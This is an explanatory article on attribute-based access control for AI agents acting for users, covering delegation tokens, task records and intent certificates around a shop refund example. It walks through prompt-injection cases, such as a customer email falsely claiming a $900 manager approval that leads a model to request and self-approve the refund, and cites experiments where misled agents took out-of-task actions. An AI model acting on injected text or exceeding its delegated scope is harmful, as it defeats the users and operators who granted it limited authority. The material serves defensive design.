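# Attribute-based access policies for AI agents that act for a human

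## Attribute-based access control and the agent as requester

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) is a method of deciding who may do what in a computer system. An ABAC system evaluates each request using facts about who is asking, what they want to use, what they want to do with it, and the circumstances at the time. Older methods keep a list of permitted names for each file or service, or assign employees to roles that each have a fixed set of permissions. With ABAC, a hospital can let every nurse practitioner in cardiology view the records of heart patients without naming any nurse or patient in the rule.

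The requester in an attribute-based access control system has usually been a person or a program written to do one job. Since about 2023, it has increasingly been an AI agent, software that uses a language model to choose actions on a person's behalf. The facts about an agent's request come from sources that differ greatly in reliability, including text that the model itself writes.

### From attributes to a decision

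The usual reference for attribute-based access control (ABAC) is the *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo et al., 2014), Special Publication 800-162 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines ABAC as a method that grants or denies a subject's request to perform an operation on an object, based on the attributes of the subject and the object, environment conditions, and policies that refer to these. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "department = cardiology". The subject is whoever makes the request, and the object, or resource, is whatever the system protects. Environment conditions, such as the time of day or the current threat level, belong to neither the subject nor the object.

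The action is commonly treated as a fourth element with attributes, though the NIST guide is not quite consistent about this. In the abstract, Hu and colleagues mention attributes of the requested operations, but in the body they argue that operations have none, because the only one would be "operation = read", which would add nothing. XACML, an established policy language, does give actions attributes. This is more convenient for refunds, because a refund's amount matters a good deal.

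A policy is then a function. It takes the attributes of subject, resource, action and environment and returns one of two values:

f(subject, resource, action, environment) → {permit, deny}

More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, describe the common way to build this function from rules. Each rule specifies conditions on the subject, object, and environment, and the operations it governs. In their library example, one rule lets science faculty borrow journals during open hours. The system permits a request if at least one rule fully matches it, and denies it otherwise.

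Consider Maya, a support representative at an online shop, who may refund up to $200. Suppose that the shop's policy has two rules, which its engineers might write in XACML or in a newer language such as Cedar:

- Rule 1: permit a refund if the amount is no more than the order's value and no more than the user's refund limit.
- Rule 2: permit a refund if the amount is no more than the sum a manager has approved for that order.

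Rule 2 exists because managers sometimes grant compensation above the price of the goods. A manager does so by entering the sum in the order database under their own login.

Maya opens order 4471, worth $120, and presses the refund button. The policy enforcement point, a piece of software in front of the refund service, holds the request and passes its details to the policy decision point, which evaluates the policy. The decision point gets the values missing from the request, which are Maya's limit, the order's value, and any approved sum, from an attribute source that NIST calls a policy information point. Rule 1 matches because the $120 refund exceeds neither the order's value of $120 nor Maya's limit of $200. The decision point returns "permit" and the enforcement point releases the refund. These steps are authorization, which is separate from authentication, the check that the person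 at the keyboard is Maya. That check happened earlier, when she logged in.

### The language model as requester

In the NIST guide, Hu and colleagues allow the subject of a request to be a "non-person entity", such as an autonomous service. They add that every operation a computer performs must be on behalf of a person or organization with the authority for it. For simplicity, they then treat "subject" and "user" as synonyms, but this doesn't work when an agent acts for Maya, because she is the user and the agent makes the request.

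*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes language-model agents as systems that use tools to retrieve information, invoke services and change external state for a user. The user typically states a goal, and the agent selects the operations. A model can only produce output such as text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. Other software then runs the function. For Maya's refund, the model would choose a function such as issue_refund, along with the order number and the amount.

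Many agents send their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services, which Anthropic launched with *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The shop would put its refund function on an MCP server. The agent's software, as the client, would ask the server for a list of functions and call the ones the model picks. When the MCP project released the current version in July 2026, it reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification's chapter on tools, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), describes them as "model-controlled". It requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, and it recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call.

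The new version puts the tool's name in a header of the web request, so a gateway can route or authorize the call without reading the message body. The arguments stay in the body unless the server marks them for copying into a header. A gateway that reads only headers may therefore be able to identify a refund request but not distinguish a $12 refund from a $900 one.

The client attaches an access token to each request to a protected server. An authorization server issues this token, normally after the user has logged in and agreed. Many tokens carry signed claims, which are statements such as the user's identity or role. The issuer's signature lets the recipient detect any alteration. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires MCP servers to reject any token not issued for them. However, authorization is optional in the protocol, and many operators do without it. *Access Control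 for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which 40.55% exposed tools with no authentication.

A token's signature covers only the claims inside the token, not the arguments of the tool call sent with it, so a valid token can accompany an absurd request.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say that a service receiving such a request should be able to verify that the requester is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. They propose a signed credential that links the agent, user and permissions and builds on widely used login standards. (Token exchange, in which an authorization server swaps one token for another, can serve a similar purpose.) They also explain why a written instruction is a poor substitute. If a traveller pasted card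 details and a budget into the agent's prompt, the budget would hold only as long as the model followed it. South and colleagues would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit.

Models do not reliably follow such instructions, partly because of prompt injection, which occurs when an agent reads a web page, document or email and the model treats text in it as an instruction. Security engineers usually class this as a weakness of the model, but Wei and Xiong class it as an attack on the inputs to the access decision, since a document containing the words "also copy Bob" is data that could be mistaken for authority. In their view, better-trained models will not be enough, and the authorization layer has to keep data and authority separate.

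The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

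Hardy argues that the fundamental problem was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and could not specify which to use for which file. Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the output or the operating system's check. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and convey the right to write to it. A user could then give the compiler only those files that the user was entitled to overwrite.

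An agent is a deputy of this kind. It works with Maya's authority and any authority the shop has given it, and the refund service behind it may hold a payment credential with no limit. Order numbers and amounts in a tool call are only names and figures, like the name of the billing file. The MCP specification applies the same principle to identifiers that a server issues and the model later passes back. For authenticated servers, it states that "a handle is a name, not a capability" and that the server should check the caller's authorization on every call.

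### A $900 refund on a $120 order

Maya now delegates the job by asking an agent to refund order 4471. The shop has given the agent its own limit of $150 per refund. While collecting the facts, the agent reads the customer's latest email, which falsely claims that a manager approved $900. The model then writes a tool call for a $900 refund and enters $900 in the tool's field for the approved sum.

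| Attribute | Value | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating user | Maya | Subject | Token claim |
| User's role | Support representative | Subject | Token claim |
| User's refund limit | $200 | Subject | Token claim |
| Agent's identity | The shop's support agent | Subject | Token claim |
| Agent's ceiling | $150 | Subject | Token claim |
| Current task | Refund order 4471, with a limit and an expiry | Subject | Task record on the shop's server |
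| Order value | $120 | Resource | Order database |
| Time of request | Now | Environment | Server clock |
| Operation | Issue a refund | Action | Tool call, chosen by the model |
| Order to refund | 4471 | Resource | Tool call, chosen by the model |
| Amount | $900 | Action | Tool call, chosen by the model |
| Approved sum | $900 | Action | Tool call, copied by the model from the customer's email |

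The order database and the clock work as they did when Maya pressed the button herself, but the facts about the requester and the request now come from credentials, the task record and the model.

Credentials are the most reliable of these, because an issuer vouches for every claim, but they describe Maya's job in general, not what she wants this afternoon. The task record, held on the server, describes what the user is asking for now. Hu and colleagues already include a subject's "current tasking" among the possible subject attributes, but say that somebody must assure the quality of such data. The record's accuracy depends on the process that turned Maya's sentence into fields. Nobody vouches for the model's own statements. Some will be right, as the order number is here, and others will repeat what a stranger wrote in an email.

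Under the shop's policy, Rule 1 does not match this request, since $900 exceeds both the order's value and Maya's limit. Rule 2 compares the amount with the approved sum. If the decision point looks up that sum in the order database, it finds none and returns "deny". If it takes the sum from the tool call, it finds $900, which covers the requested amount, and returns "permit". The policy and the way it is evaluated are the same in both cases. The model entered $900 as both the requested amount and the approved sum. The first entry did no harm, because a decision point is meant to check requested amounts against limits, but the second let the model set the limit for its own request.

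The email doesn't need to contain an instruction. "Refund me $900 at once" would be a plain case of prompt injection, but a filter that searches for commands could easily miss a false statement of fact such as "your manager approved $900."

### Two assumptions that no longer hold

NIST assumes that ABAC attributes come from trusted authorities, such as a personnel department for names or a security office for clearances. Hu and colleagues insist that people must not be able to alter their own clearance, that subjects must not be able to change an object's attributes to influence a decision, and that environment values must be tamper-proof. They acknowledge that ABAC needs many more trust relationships than a simple access list and depends in part on the bodies that issue the attributes. They also describe "metaattributes", facts about an attribute that a policy may consider, such as who issued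 it and how far to trust it.

By those standards, the approval field in the refund tool is just a design error, because the requester supplied its own evidence. A defender of ABAC could fairly add that the method is sound and that the shop broke its assumption. The shop can fix this by taking the approval from the order database, but some facts aren't issued by any authority. The email may be the only record of whether the customer is complaining about a damaged parcel or a late one. If the refund rules depend on that fact, someone or something has to read the email and report it, and in an automated process the model does this.

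Access control has also relied on trusted code to fix which requests a program can make. Wei and Xiong trace this assumption back to the protection schemes of the 1960s and 1970s, and Zhou and Zhang make the same contrast with conventional distributed systems, where programmers decide in advance which component calls which. Both papers argue from the structure of the systems rather than from experiments, but the refund example shows the difference. The code behind Maya's button takes the order number from the page she has open and the amount from the order. A programmer wrote that code and could test it, and it cannot switch to a different customer. An agent composes each request as it runs, from a context that mixes Maya's instructions with whatever it has read.

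Suppose, then, that the model asks for a $140 refund on some other order, worth $140. The amount is within that order's value, Maya's $200 limit and the agent's $150 ceiling. The token is genuine, the order database is accurate, and Rule 1 matches. Maya could have made this refund herself, and a decision point has never been able to determine whether a permitted request is wise. But when she pressed the button, the request was at least hers. Here she asked for something else, and the task record is the only attribute in the table that could show this.

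## Combining the attributes of the user and the agent

The $900 request came with facts about two subjects, Maya and the agent, but the shop's policy is written for one. Rule 1 compares the amount with "the user's refund limit". An engineer has to decide whether that means Maya's $200, the agent's $150, or a figure calculated from both. The decision point can apply that choice only if the token identifies both Maya and the agent.

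### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth is a family of standards that lets an application use part of a person's account without knowing the password. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an Internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, a program sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person it works for, and may add an actor token, which represents the program itself.

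With a subject token alone, the only possible result is impersonation. The new token names Maya, and a service that receives it is for all practical purposes dealing with Maya. With both tokens, the server may instead issue a token for delegation, which names both parties. In a JSON Web Token, the usual signed format, the `sub` field holds the subject and the `act` field holds the actor:

```
{
  "sub": "maya@shop.example",
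  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

Under impersonation, a policy can test Maya's role and her $200 limit, but it can't apply the agent's ceiling because the token doesn't show that an agent is involved. Under delegation, the policy can also apply the agent's ceiling. Maya's original token may also contain a `may_act` field that names who is allowed to act for her, and the authorization server can check this field before it exchanges the token.

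Jones and colleagues, however, confine the `act` field to claims about the actor's identity, so an expiry time inside it has no meaning. The field also doesn't show that the actor is software, and in the standard's own example the actor is an administrator. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a separate field for the type of actor. The agent's $150 ceiling also has to go elsewhere. It could go in the "agent-ID token" that South and colleagues propose, which describes the agent's capabilities and limitations.

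South and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which missing facts about an agent cause harm without any attacker. A physician's agent, which can process only text, logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and gives it a record that includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the physician overlooks the agent's standard caveat that it did not use all the information. If the portal had had information about the agent's limits, it could have requested that a human review the video.

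A token that names both the user and the agent does not determine what they may do together. *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, a blog post by the security company CyberArk, points out that token exchange does not by itself limit the new token to the permissions of either party. The authorization server or the decision point has to impose that limit.

### "Speaks for" and "on behalf of"

Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, worked out the logic of this in 1993, when the delegate was typically a workstation. Their basic formula is "A says s", where A is a principal (a person, machine or program) and s is a statement or a request. One principal may speak for another, written A ⇒ B, and the main axiom is:

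(A ⇒ B) ⊃ ((A says s) ⊃ (B says s))

The sign ⊃ means "implies". If the service accepts that the agent speaks for Maya, every request from the agent counts as a request from Maya, which corresponds to impersonation.

To describe delegation, Abadi and colleagues start with quotation. "B quoting A", written B|A, says s when B says that A says s. Anyone can quote anyone, so the agent's report that Maya wants a refund proves nothing about Maya. The stronger form, "B for A", also requires evidence that A delegated to B. They define it with an imaginary delegation server, D, that backs the quotations of genuine delegates:

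B for A = (B ∧ D)|A

Here B ∧ D stands for B and D making the same statement. The derivation for a refund takes three steps:

1. Maya delegates by declaring that whenever the agent quotes her, D quotes her too: (agent|Maya) ⇒ (D|Maya).
2. The agent says that Maya says "refund order 4471". By Maya's declaration, D says that Maya says so as well.
3. The agent and D are now both quoting Maya, so "agent for Maya" says "refund order 4471".

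The refund service then looks for "agent for Maya" on its access list. An entry for Maya alone is not enough, because the calculus has no general rule by which "agent for Maya" speaks for Maya. The service's owner decides what the pair may do, and could grant it fewer or more permissions than Maya has. Abadi and colleagues conclude that the meaning of delegation is "a matter of policy or convention". An access list can record that convention for each pair, but an attribute-based policy is meant to avoid naming every pair, so it has to compute a pair's permissions from the attributes of the user and the agent.

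### A rule for each kind of fact

Wei and Xiong's definition of attenuation is close to a general rule. Under this definition, one grant is no wider than another if the first permits no additional effects, keeps all of the second's obligations and constraints, and is valid only when the second is valid. Most of the rules below follow if the combined authority of Maya and the agent must be no wider than the authority of either one.

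| Kind of fact | Rule | Maya and the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission set | Intersection | Maya may view orders, issue refunds and edit addresses; the agent may view orders, issue refunds and send email. Together they may view orders and issue refunds. |
| Numerical limit | Minimum | $200 and $150 give $150 |
| Expiry | The earlier time | 17:00 and 14:10 give 14:10 |
| Obligation, such as logging | Keep both parties' obligations | Log the refund and notify the team lead |
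| Fact about the agent only | Keep it under the agent's name | Operator, model version |
| Fact about the user only | Keep it under the user's name | Multi-factor login at 9:02 |

Taking the minimum of two limits is the same as intersecting the ranges they allow. With limits of $200 and $150, only amounts up to $150 satisfy both. The minimum works only when a higher number permits more. When a higher number restricts more, the maximum applies instead. If Maya's refunds had to wait one day before payout and the agent's had to wait three, the combined wait would be three days.

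Some of the agent's attributes have no counterpart in the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, suggests recording the agent's model, provider and version. Maya has no version to combine with the agent's, so a policy can use the agent's alone, for example to block a version with a known fault, whoever is using it.

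If Maya completed a multi-factor login at 9:02 by entering a code from her phone, that shows she was present then, but not who wrote a request at 9:40. A rule that requires a recent login before a large refund is usually meant to ensure that a person is at the keyboard, so Maya's login shouldn't satisfy it when the agent is asking. If an authorization server copies all of Maya's claims into the agent's token, however, the agent's request will satisfy the rule. The shop should ask Maya to approve the refund herself.

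Age works differently because an agent has none. South and colleagues note that Australia's age checks for social media could shut out agents that act for adults. CyberArk uses this example to argue that granting only the permissions the user and agent share is not always right. That is true if the policy tests the agent's age, but the law is concerned with the person, so the policy can test only the user's age.

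### Maya's refund

The simplest way to combine the limits is to replace Maya's $200 with the lower of her limit and the agent's, $150, and evaluate the policy once. Rule 1 then permits a refund of up to $120 on order 4471, because the order's value of $120 is below both limits, and rejects a refund of $900.

Rule 2, however, does not use a refund limit. If a manager really had entered an approved sum of $900 in the order database, Rule 2 would permit the agent to refund $900, six times the agent's $150 ceiling. Merging a ceiling into an attribute restricts only the rules that use that attribute. To apply the ceiling to every refund, the shop should check the agent separately, with a rule that permits refunds of up to $150, and require both checks to pass.

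| Request | Check on Maya | Check on the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 on order 4471 | Permit (Rule 1) | Permit | Permit |
| $180 on an order worth $180 | Permit (Rule 1) | Deny | Deny |
| $900 on order 4471, no approved sum in the database | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| $900 on order 4471, manager's approval in the database | Permit (Rule 2) | Deny | Deny |
| $140 on the wrong order, worth $140 | Permit (Rule 1) | Permit | Permit |

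Maya can still issue the $180 refund and the approved $900 refund by pressing the button herself. The policy still allows the refund on the wrong order.

### Why intersecting attributes is not intersecting permissions

To evaluate the policy once instead of twice, an engineer might keep only the attributes that the user and the agent share. This can widen access. Let U be the user's attributes, A the agent's, and P(S) the set of actions that the policy permits to a subject with attributes S. The aim is to permit only P(U) ∩ P(A), the actions open to both, but the single check permits P(U ∩ A), which can include other actions.

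Suppose that Omar, a contractor, works in support. The policy lets support staff export the customer list but denies this to contractors.

- U = {support, contractor}, so P(U) = ∅.
- A = {support}, so P(A) = {export}.
- Intersecting the permissions gives P(U) ∩ P(A) = ∅.
- Intersecting the attributes first gives U ∩ A = {support}, so P(U ∩ A) = {export}.

The agent can now export the list for Omar, who may not export it himself. The intersection removed the attribute "contractor", which was the reason to deny the export.

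The shortcut of evaluating the policy on only the shared attributes, U ∩ A, is safe if adding an attribute never removes a permission. P(U ∩ A) is then a subset of both P(U) and P(A). A rule that denies access to contractors breaks this condition. Even without such rules, the shortcut can be too strict. If either "support" or "finance" is enough to view an order, a support representative and a finance agent may each view it, but the shortcut denies them access because they share no attribute.

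Taking the union of the attributes fixes Omar's case, but the union can satisfy a rule that neither the user nor the agent satisfies alone. For example, a rule might open fraud cases only to people who are both in support and trained in fraud. If Omar has only the first attribute and the agent has only the second, the union satisfies the rule.

Evaluating the user and the agent separately gives exactly the permissions they share, P(U) ∩ P(A), whatever the rules contain. It also lets the shop use different rules for people and for agents. Rules about the pair, such as "this agent may work for support staff but not for the payroll office", need an extra check because they depend on the attributes of both.

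### May an agent hold rights that its user lacks?

If both parties must pass, the agent can never do for Maya what Maya could not do herself. *Delegated access for AI agents* (2026), a post by WorkOS, which sells login and access software, calls this the "intersection rule". In its example of the danger of omitting the rule, a developer's agent has permission to read secrets, and the developer has permission to post in a chat channel. The agent posts a comparison of two configurations, and fifty people see a live payment key. Each party stays within its own permissions, but the agent reads secrets for a developer whom the company meant to keep away from them.

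In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues reach a similar position from the principle that nobody can delegate a permission they don't have. If a request draws its authority from Maya, the agent's other rights can't add to it. They also retell Hardy's story, in which the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing file.

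Abadi and colleagues give the best counterexample. A user may be allowed to run a program file but not to read it. The computer has to read the file to run it, so a file server may let a trusted computer read files that its user cannot, "in the belief that these files will not be shown to the user". This access depends on a guarantee that the computer can provide and the user can't. Many ordinary systems depend on this arrangement. For example, the shop's refund service may hold a payment credential that Maya never handles.

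The disagreement is therefore about whether the party with the extra right will reliably keep its results from the user. Engineers can inspect and test the code that loads a program, but they can't get the same assurance from a language model, which may repeat whatever it has read, especially if text in its context prompts it to. The argument of Abadi and colleagues supports giving extra rights to a conventional service that the agent calls. If Maya may not see a customer's fraud file, a scoring service could read the file and return only "high" or "low". The agent could not quote the file, though the shop would have to accept that the score reveals something about it.

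South's white paper notes that some agents alternate between acting independently and acting for a user. When an agent runs a nightly stock check, there is no user whose rights could limit it. The agent needs its own permissions for that job, and the shop should prevent it from using them when it works for Maya, for example by issuing a separate token for each kind of work.

### Delegation as a stored relationship

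A system can also represent delegation as a stored relationship instead of a token. OpenFGA, an open-source authorization engine modelled on Google's Zanzibar system, stores relationships such as "Maya delegates to the support agent" and follows them to decide whether to allow access. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* describes permissions in this approach as "delegated, not copied". When an administrator deletes the relationship, the agent loses the access that depended on it, but Maya keeps hers.

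Exchanged tokens don't have this property. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one. Whether cancelling the old token also cancels the new one depends on the implementation.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add agents to an existing set of relationships between people and resources. An agent may view a folder only if two conditions hold:

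- It has an active session in the folder's scope, meaning the department or project that the folder belongs to.
- A chain of delegations leads to it from a person who may view the folder.

Each delegation can carry a condition, such as an expiry time. In one example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which passes on to a document reader only the right to view documents. One document contains an instruction to push code to production. The instruction may mislead the document reader, but the engine refuses any attempt to push code because the document reader has no right to access the repository.

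Ibrahim and Li prove that their additions leave every person's access unchanged. They also timed 1,000 operations in each of 13 synthetic settings based on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest, with about 786,000 stored relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, 1.3 times as long as without agents. The mean time was 2.2 times that without agents, so some checks were much slower.

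Their main theorem guarantees that whenever an agent gets access, some person with that access has delegated to it, directly or through other agents, but that person need not be the one the agent is serving now. Suppose that Maya and a fraud investigator, Priya, both delegate to the support agent, and that only Priya may view fraud files. With a session in the right scope, the agent may view them too, even while it is answering Maya, because the check covers only the agent and the file. The shop can prevent this by also checking that Maya may view the file and has delegated to the agent, or by giving the agent a separate identity for each user.

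### Chains of agents

Suppose the support agent hands the payout to a payments agent and grants it only what the job needs, a refund of up to $120 on order 4471 within ten minutes. Wei and Xiong prove by induction that if every agent in a chain narrows its grant in this way, no agent can exceed the first grant. Each grant is no wider than the one before it, so none is wider than the first.

The theorem assumes that an enforcement point verifies the credential for every step and tests the request against the terms of the grant. If the refund service reads only a general label such as "refunds", the $120 limit has no effect, even though each agent narrowed its grant correctly. The theorem also applies to each grant separately, not to the total, so two sub-agents with permission for one refund each can issue two between them.

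Token exchange can record a chain of actors by nesting one `act` field inside another. The payments agent would appear as the current actor, with the support agent nested inside it as an earlier actor. But Jones and colleagues say that services must ignore earlier actors when they decide on access, so the refund service can't apply the support agent's $150 limit by finding that agent's name in the chain. The authorization server has to include the limit in the new token. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) object that the standard also lacks common rules for preserving or validating the chain, and they propose six ways to do so.

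Going back to the authorization server at each step takes time, but it keeps control in one place. South's white paper compares this with Macaroons and Biscuits, token formats that let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. These suit agents from different organizations, but if Maya withdraws her permission, there is no clear way to cancel the narrower tokens that agents have already passed on. South suggests capping the number of operations each token allows, to limit the damage until the withdrawal takes effect. Verification is fast. Wei and Xiong cite a technical report on a system called cA2A that measured about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

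Engineers could also limit the length of a chain, or forbid agents to delegate at all. Ibrahim and Li include a maximum depth as an option. Bucci and colleagues think that such bans make systems less secure, because an agent that can't delegate can share its secret with another agent or relay the other agent's requests as its own. In both cases, the log names the wrong party. They offer no measurements, but the objection holds for relaying in particular, because a decision point can't distinguish a relayed request from the first agent's own, so a depth limit controls only the delegations that agents declare.

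### One agent for several people

OAuth assumes that an application acts for one person, but teams increasingly share an agent in a chat channel. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in such a channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can. If it uses that data in an answer, everyone in the channel sees it. Checking the officer's and the agent's permissions separately doesn't prevent this, because both are allowed to read salaries.

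For information that the agent will post, the relevant people are the readers. The agent should use only what it and every member of the channel may see:

readable = R(agent) ∩ R(member 1) ∩ … ∩ R(member n)

If the agent may use only items that every member of a channel may read, the member with the least access can determine what the agent may use, and in a large channel that may be very little. People who join later may also be able to read old messages, so a check at the time of posting may not cover everyone who eventually reads them.

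A refund in the same channel needs a different rule. If Maya asks for one, her rights and the agent's determine whether it goes ahead, and the members' rights determine which details the agent may post about it. It would make no sense to require every colleague who can see her message to have the right to issue refunds. South thinks attribute-based policies can handle such cases, though with some complexity, and notes that no popular protocol supports shared agents.

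The decision point also needs the identity of the channel member who made the request. The chat software can supply this from the sender's login, whereas the model might confuse two people in a long conversation. Auth0, another identity company, recommends recording which user started each task and which agent carries it out, so that an agent acting for one user can't complete a task that another user created.

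## Limiting authority to the current task

Maya and the agent are both allowed to refund $140 on an order worth $140, so checks on the two of them can't catch a refund on the wrong order. Maya's permissions cover everything her job might require. She can refund any order in the shop because any customer might call, but at 14:00 she asked for one refund, on order 4471. The shop can record that request on its server and treat the record's fields as attributes. A refund must then pass a third check, alongside those on Maya and the agent:

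- Task check: permit a refund if the order is the one in the task record, the amount is within the record's limit, the record has not expired, and the agent has not already made the refund.

### Why narrower permissions don't solve the problem

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, distinguish an operator, which is a tool such as "transfer", from an operation, which is a tool together with its arguments, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". An OAuth scope, the label in a token that describes what its holder may do, normally covers only the operator. A scope such as "transfer up to $500" is narrower, but it still lets an agent transfer $499 when the user agreed to only $100. A newer OAuth extension can carry exact amounts, but only if they are fixed when the user agrees. It can't express "a quarter of my balance", which depends on what the bank returns later.

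*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested whether limiting an agent's credentials to its current task prevents actions outside that task. Five small open-weight models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, in which they read text containing a malicious instruction. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's next tool call and sent the identical call to the service under different credentials, so any difference in outcome came from the credentials. With a token that allowed any action, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the models' decisions led to an action outside the task. With credentials limited to the task's actions and resources, none did, and the service refused no legitimate calls.

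The zero result follows almost directly from the experiment's design, because Hagverdiyev wrote each task's permitted actions by hand and counted any other action as harmful. The experiment confirms that a service can enforce a correct task record even when an attacker has misled the model, but producing a correct record from what the user typed is harder.

### Tasks and purposes before AI agents

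Researchers proposed limiting permissions to a task long before language models. Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, took paper forms as their model. When a clerk signs a sales order, the signature permits certain further actions for a limited time. Computer permissions, they argued, tend to start too early or too late and to remain in force long after the work ends. A classical permission combines a subject (S), an object (O) and an action (A), and they added two more elements:

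P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

U stands for usage and validity counts, and AS for the "authorization-step", the equivalent of one signature. Each use of a permission lowers its count, and the system withdraws the permission when the count runs out. The system can also put a step on hold, which suspends its permissions without cancelling them. For Maya, a step could allow one refund on order 4471 and nothing afterwards. Thomas and Sandhu designed for workflows that somebody had modelled in advance, but Maya's task is given as a sentence.

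Purpose-based access control addresses a related problem in privacy. As Byun and Li point out, a privacy policy typically limits the purposes for which a company may use data, without specifying which employees may see it. A company might promise to use customers' details only for billing and customer service. To enforce this, its systems must know the purpose of each request. They could ask the requester, who may lie. They could also assign purposes to roles, but an employee who handles both billing and marketing could then use billing data for marketing. Kabir, Wang and Bertino (2011), in *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles*, instead verify the purpose from attributes of the requester and the context, together with the authorization policies.

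When an agent makes the request, the model supplies the declared purpose, which has no more backing than the approved sum of $900. A task record is more reliable if the server creates it from Maya's own message.

### Intent certificates

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, develop a detailed form of task record, which they call an intent certificate. They define intent by what the user wrote, not by what the user was thinking:

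- Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it.
- Inferred intent is the software's interpretation of the request.
- Authorized intent is the part of that interpretation that the standing policy allows.

If Maya wrote "refund order 4471 and delete the customer's account", the inferred intent would include the deletion, but the authorized intent would include it only if both she and the agent had permission to delete accounts.

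A tool gateway, an enforcement point between the agent and all its tools, creates and applies the certificate as follows:

1. The gateway takes the user's authenticated message. The agent may use attachments, web pages, tool results and its own earlier replies for planning, but the gateway does not derive the certificate from them.
2. Rules, a language model, or a combination of the two convert the message into permitted and forbidden kinds of action, the resources concerned, and limits.
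3. The gateway derives a policy for the session that is no more permissive than the standing policy, which Zhu and Wang write as P_session ⪯ P_static.
4. It removes the tools that the task doesn't need from the list shown to the model.
5. When the model proposes a call, the gateway compares the arguments and the expected effect with the certificate.
6. It then denies the call, asks the user to clarify, saves a draft for review, calculates the effects in advance, asks for confirmation, or executes the call.

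In a simplified version of their format, the certificate for Maya's request might be:

```
{
  "user": "maya@shop.example",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "message_hash": "sha256:...",
  "allowed": ["read_order", "refund"],
  "denied": ["edit_address", "export", "delete"],
  "order": "4471",
  "max_amount": 120,
  "max_refunds": 1,
  "expires": "14:10"
}
```

Maya specified only the action and the order number, so the server fills in the amount, $120, from the order database. The hash, a short fingerprint of her message, ties the certificate to what she wrote.

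| Request | Checks on Maya and the agent | Task check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 on order 4471 | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| The same refund a second time | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| $120 on order 4471 at 14:30 | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| $140 on the wrong order, worth $140 | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| $12 on order 4471 | Permit | Permit | Permit |

The $12 refund passes because the certificate sets a maximum, not an exact amount. If Maya mistyped the order number, the certificate would authorize a refund on the order she typed.

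Because every call must still pass the standing policy, a certificate can't give the agent any new permission, even if an attacker controls the software that writes certificates. Confining the agent to Maya's request is harder, because the certificate has to be accurate and the gateway has to estimate correctly what each tool will do.

### What the tests of certificates found

Zhu and Wang added certificates to OpenPort, a gateway they had helped design. OpenPort already saved risky changes as drafts for a person to review. They first ran 176 synthetic tasks, 74 of which contained an attack or an ambiguous request. Without certificates, the gateway failed on all 74, by showing the model a high-risk tool that the task didn't need or by accepting a request outside the task. It failed on none with certificates that Zhu and Wang had specified themselves. The drafts were enough to prevent any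 harmful action from being completed, with or without certificates.

A 12-task test separated the effects of filtering the tool list from those of checking the arguments. With filtering alone, two of the seven attack or ambiguous tasks still ended in an unsafe action, because the agent can pass an excessive amount to a tool that the task needs. The argument check alone prevented all unsafe actions.

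Zhu and Wang then had three open-weight models write the certificates and choose the tool calls. Of the 306 trials, 198 contained an attack or an ambiguous request and 108 were ordinary tasks. None of the 198 ended in a completed unsafe action, but the gateway accepted 40 unsafe requests as drafts. The rate of unsafe drafts ranged from 0.09 to 0.27 across the three models. Zhu and Wang count these drafts as failures because they take up reviewers' time and a reviewer may approve one by mistake. In 24 of the 40, the request exceeded the user's amount, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it.

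The system was also of little use for ordinary tasks. None of the 108 finished without review. In 36 the agent produced a draft, and in 67 it made a malformed call. Zhu and Wang rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules that standardized the certificates' field names and required explicit limits. This removed all 40 unsafe drafts but reduced the useful drafts from 36 to 15. They wrote these rules after examining the failures, so the rules might work less well on new cases. They also did not test the same models on OpenPort without certificates, so the drafts alone may explain why no unsafe action was completed.

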